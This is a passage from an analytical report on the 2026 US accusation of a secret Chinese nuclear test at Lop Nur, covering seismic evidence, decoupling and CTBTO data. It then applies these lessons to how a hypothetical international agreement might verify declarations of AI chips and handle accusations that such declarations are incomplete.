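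Earlier American claims had been more cautious. In 2019, the State Department wrote that China had "probably" carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons the year before, but did not conclude that China had broken the treaty (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The department also expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur throughout 2019 (Tate, *US concerned about China's activities at Lop Nur nuclear weapons test site*). Neither DiNanno nor Yeaw explained what had since made the government certain; Yeaw said only that he had examined "additional data".

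### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and produces compressional waves (P-waves), which arrive first, and stronger shear waves (S-waves), which shake the ground from side to side. An explosion pushes outward in every direction at once, so it produces strong P-waves and hardly any S-waves. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also look at depth, since nobody can set off a bomb tens of kilometres underground. In the newspaper column *Not My Fault*, Dengler (2026) recalls that most students in her introductory course could pick out the explosion when she put two recordings on the final exam.

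Small events are much harder to classify because background vibration can mask part of the signal. China's ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Each one-unit increase in magnitude means roughly ten times as much ground motion, so the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as much as the June 2020 event.

Even a clear seismic signal of an explosion would not show that the explosion was nuclear, because a few tonnes of ordinary explosive can move the ground as much as a very small nuclear device. Yeaw nevertheless said it was "pretty obvious" from the seismic recordings that the blast had involved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. To establish that, the United States would need other evidence, such as radioactive gas from the site or an intercepted conversation between weapons scientists.

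### How a cavity weakens the signal

A bomb packed tightly into rock pushes directly on it when it explodes, sending out strong waves. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity instead, much of the energy goes into heating and compressing the air. The rock then receives a gentler push, and distant seismometers record a weaker signal from an equally powerful explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried the cavity method with nuclear devices.

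How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on the cavity's shape and the surrounding material. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors for nuclear tests, estimated that an unmuffled nuclear explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of perhaps tens of tonnes. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* attributes a figure of 10 tons to Yeaw, though at the Hudson Institute he said the true yield was impossible to tell. The table multiplies 10 tonnes by published estimates of how much different cavities reduce the signal.

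| Where the device explodes | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield if it looks like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly into rock | None | 10 tonnes |
| A long cavity like a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| A large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| A large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tonnes |

The figures for rock and salt come from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites. Two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research center, considered Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, so the bottom row is probably the least relevant.

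Decoupling makes the accusation hard to disprove. A strong signal would have supported the charge, and American officials could explain a weak one by saying that China had muffled the blast. Powell had protected his claim about mobile laboratories in much the same way, by telling the Security Council in advance why inspectors would have trouble finding them. The explanation is physically sound, but an observer would also expect a weak signal if there had been no test.

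However, a cavity can also leave evidence. Hiding a blast of about 1,000 tonnes requires digging out some 33,000 cubic metres of rock to make a cavity roughly 20 metres in radius. In hard rock, radioactive material may also escape through cracks.

### The CTBTO's two statements

The CTBTO's monitoring system has 307 certified stations and laboratories out of a planned 337. It detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Yeaw's main public evidence came from the Makanchi station, which is part of this international network. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff point out in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that the Trump administration had opposed the treaty that created the network.

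On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its system could detect nuclear test explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that on 22 June 2020 it had not detected any event with the characteristics of one. After Yeaw gave the exact time, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed in a second statement that the system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", but said they were far too small for anyone to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

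Both statements can be true, although they seem to conflict. Floyd first reported that nothing had met the system's standard for identifying a possible nuclear test, and later described signals below that standard. Still, a reader of the first statement could easily have concluded that the sensors had recorded nothing.

The first statement rules out an unmuffled explosion of 500 tonnes or more. It barely weakens the American claim, because the system would have reported no such explosion whether China had conducted a small muffled test or no test. The second statement confirms that the ground moved when Yeaw said it did. That gives the accusation a little support, since the absence of any signal would have counted against it, but small earthquakes and industrial blasts also move the ground.

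The second event also complicates Yeaw's account of a "singular explosion". According to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), an underground blast can cause two jolts if its cavity later collapses. Ordinary earthquakes can also cause two jolts. If Floyd's coordinates are accurate, the two events were almost 60 kilometres apart, so the second could not have been the collapse of a cavity left by the first. But seismologists cannot locate such weak events precisely, so the distance may be wrong.

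### What independent analysts found

NORSAR looked for the signal and found it. On 19 February it said that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they would be in an explosion. It also said that natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

NORSAR analyzed the signal independently of Washington but used the same recording. Dando told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that only one station had recorded it. A second analysis of that recording could not provide readings from other directions, which would show where the event was and how it radiated energy.

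Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, was more skeptical. He told Science that a chemical explosion of only a few tonnes could have caused the shaking. In his view, nothing published about the signal showed that it came from an explosion, that any explosion was nuclear, or even that it happened at the test site.

CSIS analysts Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change. They acknowledged that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel without leaving anything visible from space. China could also have dug a cavity before March, in which case the first image would already show the finished work.

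Rodgers and Bermudez also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at Lop Nur that day. The closest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away. The databases evidently did not include the two small events that the CTBTO described on 17 February, so the lack of a listed event at Lop Nur was weak evidence that no test took place.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov used waveform cross-correlation to look for events that such catalogs miss. Two events at nearly the same place produce similar recordings at the same station because their waves travel through the same rock. A computer can compare the recording of a known event with each part of a noisy new recording and find a similar signal that would otherwise be too faint to notice. The method can detect signals about ten times weaker than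 standard processing can.

Kitov used 76 known events as patterns to search the CTBTO's data from 21 to 23 June for events across a wide area around Lop Nur. He found 30, including 12 on 22 June. The CTBTO's reviewed catalog listed only one event for that day, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. Its time matches that of the distant earthquake the CSIS analysts had set aside. Most of the 30 events occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. in places with a history of activity, so Kitov thought many were mining blasts.

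His study did not identify any of the events as a nuclear test. A computer produced the list, and analysts would still have to review it. The catalog he used for the region starts in 2003, so his patterns cannot include China's acknowledged tests, which ended in 1996. Recordings of those tests might work better as patterns. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two experts at a US weapons laboratory wrote that patterns from known test sites might reveal new explosions of a few tonnes or less.

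Kitov's count still shows how easily a search can turn up a suspicious signal. Thirty events in three days would mean about 3,650 a year across the region. If one in a hundred happened near Lop Nur and one in ten of those looked like an explosion (both fractions are invented), an analyst who searched a year of recordings would find three or four suspicious signals even if China had tested nothing.

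The strength of the American case therefore depends partly on how officials chose the date. The signal at 09:18 on 22 June is strong confirmation if an informant or an intercept had already pointed to that time, but much weaker evidence if officials found it by searching old recordings for a signal that looked right. A Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence. He replied, "What I can tell you today is what I've already told you."

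### Why China might test, and why Washington might say so

China has reasons to test. It conducted only 45 acknowledged tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and it is rapidly enlarging its arsenal and designing new weapons. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve designs. Satellite pictures show new tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel he took the accusation seriously because it fitted this activity and might be based on secret intelligence.

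This evidence makes a test more plausible but does not show that one took place in June 2020. Much of the construction came later, and a government that expects others to resume testing might prepare its site without using it. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that China may have accidentally produced a small nuclear yield during a safety experiment, as American scientists did in the 1950s.

China called the accusation "completely groundless". Its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said on 11 February that Washington was fabricating a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. The same day, the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement in China's defense, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement did not rule out the test that the United States alleged, because the system could have missed one that small.

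The charge of a pretext had some basis. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that instruction just before accusing China, and Yeaw said that China's conduct helped define what "equal" meant. Washington also wanted China to join talks on limiting nuclear weapons. These motives could explain why officials made the accusation public in 2026, nearly six years after the event, but they don't show that it was false.

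Iraq was not prominent in this debate. Five reporters questioned Yeaw at the Hudson Institute about the yield, the diplomacy and the evidence, and none of them mentioned Iraq. The seismologists who doubted him talked about a weak signal at one station, and Dengler also wondered why an event from 2020 had suddenly become news. Others may have made the comparison elsewhere, but these grounds for doubt did not depend on the Iraq failure, and China could point to Trump's own announcement instead of to 2003.

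No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by 17 February 2026, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a paper from the Polish research institute PISM. Other governments may have lacked their own evidence, as many NATO members probably did about Russia's missile, or they may not have wanted to help Washington justify new tests.

### What the shared sensors changed

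The CTBTO could not determine whether China had conducted a nuclear test, but its network made the accusation easier to check than Powell's claims in 2003. Powell's audience could not examine most of his evidence, and inspectors took days or weeks to answer specific claims. Yeaw named a station, gave a magnitude and a time to the minute, and encouraged seismologists in other countries to check for themselves. The same day, the CTBTO published what it had recorded, and NORSAR published its own analysis two days later.

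Given the recordings, the United States could not credibly claim a large unmuffled explosion, and China could no longer credibly cite Floyd's first statement as proof that nothing had happened. The network also recorded a second event, an awkward fact that Yeaw had left out. Without the network, outsiders would have had to choose between an American assertion and a Chinese denial, and their opinion of each government would have mattered much more.

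Better data probably exist. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely had recordings from China's dense network, which is largely closed to foreigners. If several nearby stations recorded strong S-waves, the event was probably not an explosion. China could probably release the recordings, but its failure to do so is only weak evidence of guilt, because governments keep information about nuclear sites secret for many reasons.

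If the treaty were in force, the CTBTO could also inspect the site. Its teams could look for hidden cavities by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending vibrations through the ground and detecting their echoes. The organization planned to practice with these kinds of instruments in Namibia in 2026.

### Confidential talks and a test in Nevada

Yeaw said in February that China had received diplomatic cables about the alleged tests. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments had been quietly holding talks about China's growing arsenal amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The Russian news site Life.ru, summarizing the same report, said American negotiators wanted China to explain suspected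 extremely low-yield tests. The talks are some evidence, though not strong evidence, that American officials believed the accusation. Officials would not need to repeat in private a charge invented purely for public effect, but they could use a doubtful one to gain an advantage in negotiations.

On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its former nuclear test site in Nevada. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the aim was to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear explosions. Scientists released tracer substances along with the blast and recorded data to check their models. Because they know the explosion's size and location, they can measure how much a cavity weakens the signal instead of estimating it.

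The experiment may help the United States interpret the 2020 recording, although results from a tunnel in Nevada may not apply to the rock at Lop Nur. It also illustrates Wright's objection. The test-ban treaty does not prohibit chemical explosions, and a country can have a legitimate reason to set one off in a tunnel at an old nuclear test site. A foreign seismologist could correctly identify such a blast as an explosion but mistake it for a nuclear test.

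Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by early October Washington was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Earlier in the year, Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. Visitors to Lop Nur could look for a cavity of the right size, but short-lived radioactive gases from a 2020 test would have disappeared long ago, and China would decide which tunnels to open. Visits would be more useful for checking future activity, especially if each side could leave sensors behind.

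Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

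## A future accusation that an AI chip declaration is incomplete

No agreement appears to require countries to declare their AI chips, the specialized processors that data centers use to train or run large AI models. The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, but the published accounts describe other commitments.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also began a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed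 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A separate accord between the White House and American companies covers internal controls and outside auditors, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention chip inventories.

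On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That dispute is over access. An accusation about a chip declaration is still hypothetical, so any lesson for it from Iraq or Syria is an inference.

### Why proposals start with a declaration

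Several research groups have proposed agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI models. The most restrictive of those discussed here is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears such models could cause human extinction. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models exceeded.

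A government cannot easily see what software another country is running, but it may be able to count the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips that have few other uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity is harder to account for because it has so many uses, as are algorithms and data because they take up so little space.

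Baker, Kulp and colleagues would require companies to declare the large groups of chips they own and how they use them. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared uses were permitted and that the declaration was complete, with no chips or uses left out. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden data centers, they will monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

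How large an omission must be to matter depends on the agreement. The MIRI draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip can count as two or more. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, which would be much easier to find.

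### Counting chips

Inspectors would draw up a material balance, as they did for Iraq's bombs. They would start with the number of chips manufactured, subtract those sold abroad or scrapped, and compare the result with the declaration.

Production is the easiest part to check because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

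Sales records can then connect most chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world total.

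Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. It is not an estimate of how many chips somebody is hiding.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the world's chips, partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Smaller sites are much harder to recognize from outside.

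| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power use | What a satellite or aircraft could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

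In one test, a computer program that examined satellite pictures recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the program was not tested on sites that someone had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined government might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site.

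Electricity records provide another check. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run continuously, so the records can only suggest where inspectors should look.

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Most of the uncertainty would therefore be in the initial declaration, because it would cover chips that companies had bought and moved before anyone had to keep count.

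### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling is an obvious reason why a Chinese declaration might be incomplete. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the main public estimates of how many reached China anyway have very wide ranges. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the source of the last three rows of the table and also reports the first, which comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

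| Estimate | Method | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for 2024 alone | Number of sellers in China, multiplied by the chips each sold | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, diversion, to the end of 2025 | Chips in alleged smuggling cases, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale, over the same period | CNAS's approach, adjusted for chips that bypass these sellers | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
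| Epoch AI, combined | A weighted blend of the diversion and resale estimates | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling escapes detection. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI assumes these cases represent 10 to 80 percent of all diverted chips. The lower rate implies eight times as many smuggled chips as the higher one. Its central assumption of 25 percent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

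The resale estimate is uncertain because nobody has a complete list of sellers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Reporters had spoken to only a few dozen sellers.

### A gap of 250,000 chips

Suppose an agreement requires a country to declare every AI chip on its territory. Production and sales records imply that it has 2.0 million, give or take 300,000, but it declares 1.75 million. All the figures in this example are invented.

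The country declared 1.75 million chips, which is 250,000, or one eighth, fewer than the expected 2 million. The records are consistent with any total from 1.7 million to 2.3 million, so the declared figure is within the margin of error. A government that accused the country of hiding 250,000 chips would be claiming more than the records support.

The gap is still some evidence of an omission. Suppose the margin covers 90 percent of likely errors, and the errors follow a bell curve. A gap of exactly this size is about two and a half times as likely if the country is hiding 250,000 chips as if it is hiding none. By Bayes' rule, someone who put the chance that it was hiding that many at 20 percent should now raise it to 39 percent.

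Innocent explanations could account for most of the gap.

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips failed or their owners scrapped them | 80,000 | The dead chips themselves, or recycling records with serial numbers |
| Owners resold chips abroad | 60,000 | Export papers and the buyer's declaration |
| The records count some chips twice, once when a server company buys them and again when it sells the finished servers | 50,000 | The same serial numbers in both sales |
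| The records include chips that local companies rent in foreign data centers | 30,000 | Rental contracts and a count at the foreign site |

If the country could document all four explanations, the records would imply 1.78 million chips and the gap would shrink to 30,000.

Rented chips could cause a particularly large discrepancy for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centers by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The new American restrictions may reduce that share. A chip in Malaysia that a Singaporean company rents to a Chinese customer could appear in three declarations or in none, unless an agreement specifies whether location, ownership or use determines who declares it.

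A dishonest country could offer the same explanations, just as Iraq could have hidden bombs by claiming to have dropped them on Iran. Countries could avoid some of these disputes by keeping failed chips until inspectors had counted them.

Inspectors could also choose chips at random from the sales records and ask the country to produce each one or show what had happened to it. A sample of 400 would include about 50 missing chips if 250,000 were missing in total, and about six if 30,000 were. Choosing chips from the country's own declaration would not work, because hidden chips would not be on it. The sales records would probably miss smuggled chips too, since their paperwork gives another country as the destination.

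Other evidence could change the judgment in either direction:

- A quarter of a million H100s would use about 250 megawatts when running. If inspectors found no unexplained power use on that scale, the country would be unlikely to have one huge secret data center. It could still have 250 small ones, or a warehouse full of unused chips.
- If inspectors found even one chip that the country should have declared, they would know that the declaration was incomplete. They would not know how much else was missing, or whether the omission was deliberate.
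- Former technicians could say where they had installed chips, and inspectors could compare their accounts with purchase orders, as the OPCW did in Syria.
- Better records might reduce the margin of error to 100,000 without changing the estimate of 2.0 million. The declared figure would then fall well outside the range, and the country would have much more to explain.

A gap within the margin of error justifies questions but not yet an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification and then conduct a focused investigation. If doubts remain, they could demand more intrusive checks, ask the country to switch off some of its chips temporarily, or impose partial penalties. Resolution 1441 gave Iraq little room to correct its declaration, whereas Syria's many amendments helped the OPCW learn what its first declaration had left out. These cases suggest a chip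 agreement should allow corrections without penalty for a limited period.

### How the errors over Iraq could recur

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s because most are newer models. They may have gone to China, but the difference between the two counts cannot show that they did, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. An analyst who added all 50,000 to China's stock would repeat the error American agencies made when they treated Iraq's unaccounted-for chemicals as existing weapons.

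A government could also exaggerate how many sources support its accusation. ChinaTalk, a publication about China, estimated that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its resale estimate on CNAS's method, so ChinaTalk's estimate gives the other two less support than an independent estimate would. If CNAS misjudged how much each seller handled, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

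Epoch AI's diversion and resale estimates may also overlap. American prosecutors say employees of the server company Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, at least half of which may have reached China. The Financial Times separately reported that sellers in China had handled more than $1 billion in banned chips within a few months. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these may have been the same chips. It says averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, but this is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent.

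An agreement would also lead governments to search much harder for data centers, and they could mistake the additional discoveries for new construction. If Epoch AI expanded its catalog from 15 to 30 percent of the world's chips, the catalog would double even if no new chips had been made. American analysts may have made this kind of mistake about the trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002. To avoid it, analysts would need to check older images to see when each newly discovered data center was built, and compare the number of discoveries with the amount of searching.

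A country with smuggled chips would face a version of the cheater's dilemma. According to Epoch AI, selling these chips within China is legal, but declaring them could help American investigators identify the smugglers and give Washington a reason to tighten its export controls. China's government may not know how many smuggled chips its companies have. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, a declaration that left them all out would omit about a third of China's computing power.

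An accusation that such a declaration was incomplete would be true, but that would not mean China was using the missing chips to train a banned model. Iraq concealed other things even though it had no arsenal, and a Chinese company might conceal chips because of how it had bought them.

The United States could make it safer to declare chips honestly by promising not to use declared serial numbers in prosecutions or to justify new export controls. Syria's disclosures after Assad fell suggest that such a promise would help. But it would also reward companies that had broken American rules, and it would work only if China believed that Washington would keep it.

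### Who would do the checking

The MIRI draft relies mainly on the United States and China, which would lead the council governing the agreement and use their own intelligence to check each other. A technical body would coordinate the work. Neither country would have to trust the other's analysts, but if the two governments disagreed, everyone else might have to choose between their claims, as happened over Russia's missile.

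An international body with its own inspectors and data would reduce that problem. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA checks nuclear declarations for many countries, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles directly. Countries could combine the two arrangements. Even a body that cannot settle a dispute can supply shared data, as the CTBTO did over China's alleged nuclear test.

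Baker and colleagues do not depend on one kind of checker. They propose six "layers" of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They describe the layers as largely independent and say that each could eventually verify compliance without the others. Countries could introduce whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon, but a determined cheater could probably defeat the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

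The layers may be less independent when the question is whether a declaration is complete. Inspectors cannot attach a device to a chip they have never found, so much of the evidence would probably come from people and intelligence agencies. One engineer could contact a whistleblower program, give an interview to inspectors and talk to a foreign spy. The accuser might then count one person's story as evidence from three layers. The American agencies' reliance on Curveball shows why inspectors would need to know who supplied each report, even if they kept the name secret.

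The third proposal is a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koopmanschap and Barten compare its methods with those of the other two. All three include tracking chip production, keeping a registry of chip locations, using satellites, interviewing people, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspected sites at short notice. Only the Oxford report includes inspections of chip factories, and only MIRI's draft includes efforts to detect illegal trade. The Oxford report and MIRI's draft also include monitoring electricity use.

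Factory inspections would make the production total more reliable, and detecting illegal trade would help establish where the chips went. An inspectorate would need both to narrow the margin of error, because it could know exactly how many chips TSMC had made without knowing how many had reached China through Malaysia.

### Objections to making an accusation

Chips are small enough that a country could move them before inspectors arrived. But a working data center also needs cooling equipment and a large power supply, which are harder to remove. A country could keep chips in a warehouse, but it could not train a model there. Inspectors could also count the chips at several sites on the same day, so that a country could not show them the same chips twice.

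Because chips are easy to move, an accuser can always say that someone has moved them if inspectors find an empty building. That would make the accusation as hard to disprove as Powell's claim about mobile laboratories. The accuser could avoid this by saying beforehand what inspectors should expect to find, including the cabling and power connections that would remain if the chips had gone.

An unsuccessful search proves more when the suspected sites are large, because there are fewer large sites to check. One study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. UNMOVIC visited about 230 sites in its first two months in Iraq. At that rate, inspectors would need three months to a year to visit every data center above 10 megawatts, and 7 to 22 years to visit every one above 0.1 megawatts. A few inspections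 might disprove a claim that a country had 50,000 chips in one building, but inspectors could search for years without disproving a claim that the same chips were spread among 500 containers.

An accuser may also have a commercial motive. Bessent has said that American AI companies need to keep their technological lead, and an accusation against China could justify selling it fewer chips. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and a finding that smugglers had diverted its products could lead to tighter controls. These interests affect whose statements deserve the most weight, although they do not show whether a declaration is complete. A report by Nvidia that its own chips were missing would be more persuasive than the same report from a competitor, because it would go against Nvidia's interests and Nvidia has some of the best records of where its chips went.

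Governments might refuse to publish their evidence because it could reveal an informant or an intercepted message. They could rely as far as possible on less sensitive commercial records, such as serial numbers and shipping papers. They could also give inspectors the address of a suspected data center without saying how they found it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA already depends on such tips. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities, it had learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

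The accused country would also need to see enough of the evidence to answer the charge, as Iran argued about the laptop documents. A chip's serial number would be more useful than a summary of secret intelligence, because the country could look for it and explain where the chip was.

### Missed chips and false accusations

Baker draws nearly the opposite lesson from Iraq to the one most people drew after 2003. He focuses on the period before 1991, when Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon even though the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The inspection system concentrated on what countries had declared and was poor at finding secret facilities. It also missed secret work in Iran, Libya and Syria. Governments responded to the failure in Iraq by giving inspectors stronger powers.

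Baker considers tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding secret facilities, but they are not sufficient, since the agencies missed much of Iraq's program before 1991. That failure is a reason to investigate small gaps in a chip declaration, though not to base accusations on them, given the mistaken accusations of 2003.

The invented example shows how these aims conflict. The table compares honest countries with countries hiding 250,000 chips. It assumes that accusers rely only on the gap between the records and the declaration, and that errors again follow a bell curve.

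| Margin of error in the records | Accuse if the gap exceeds | Honest countries accused | Countries hiding 250,000 chips that escape accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100,000 | 29% | 21% |
| 300,000 | 300,000 | 5% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 125,000 | 2% | 2% |

With a margin of 300,000, a stricter rule for making accusations protects honest countries but misses most of the guilty ones. Reducing the margin to 100,000 makes both false accusations and missed violations rare. Better records would therefore prevent more errors than any rule about when to accuse.

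Those records would be easiest to create before anyone makes an accusation. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen later, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For chips, governments could begin by recording each serial number at the factory and requiring owners to report when they sell or scrap a chip.
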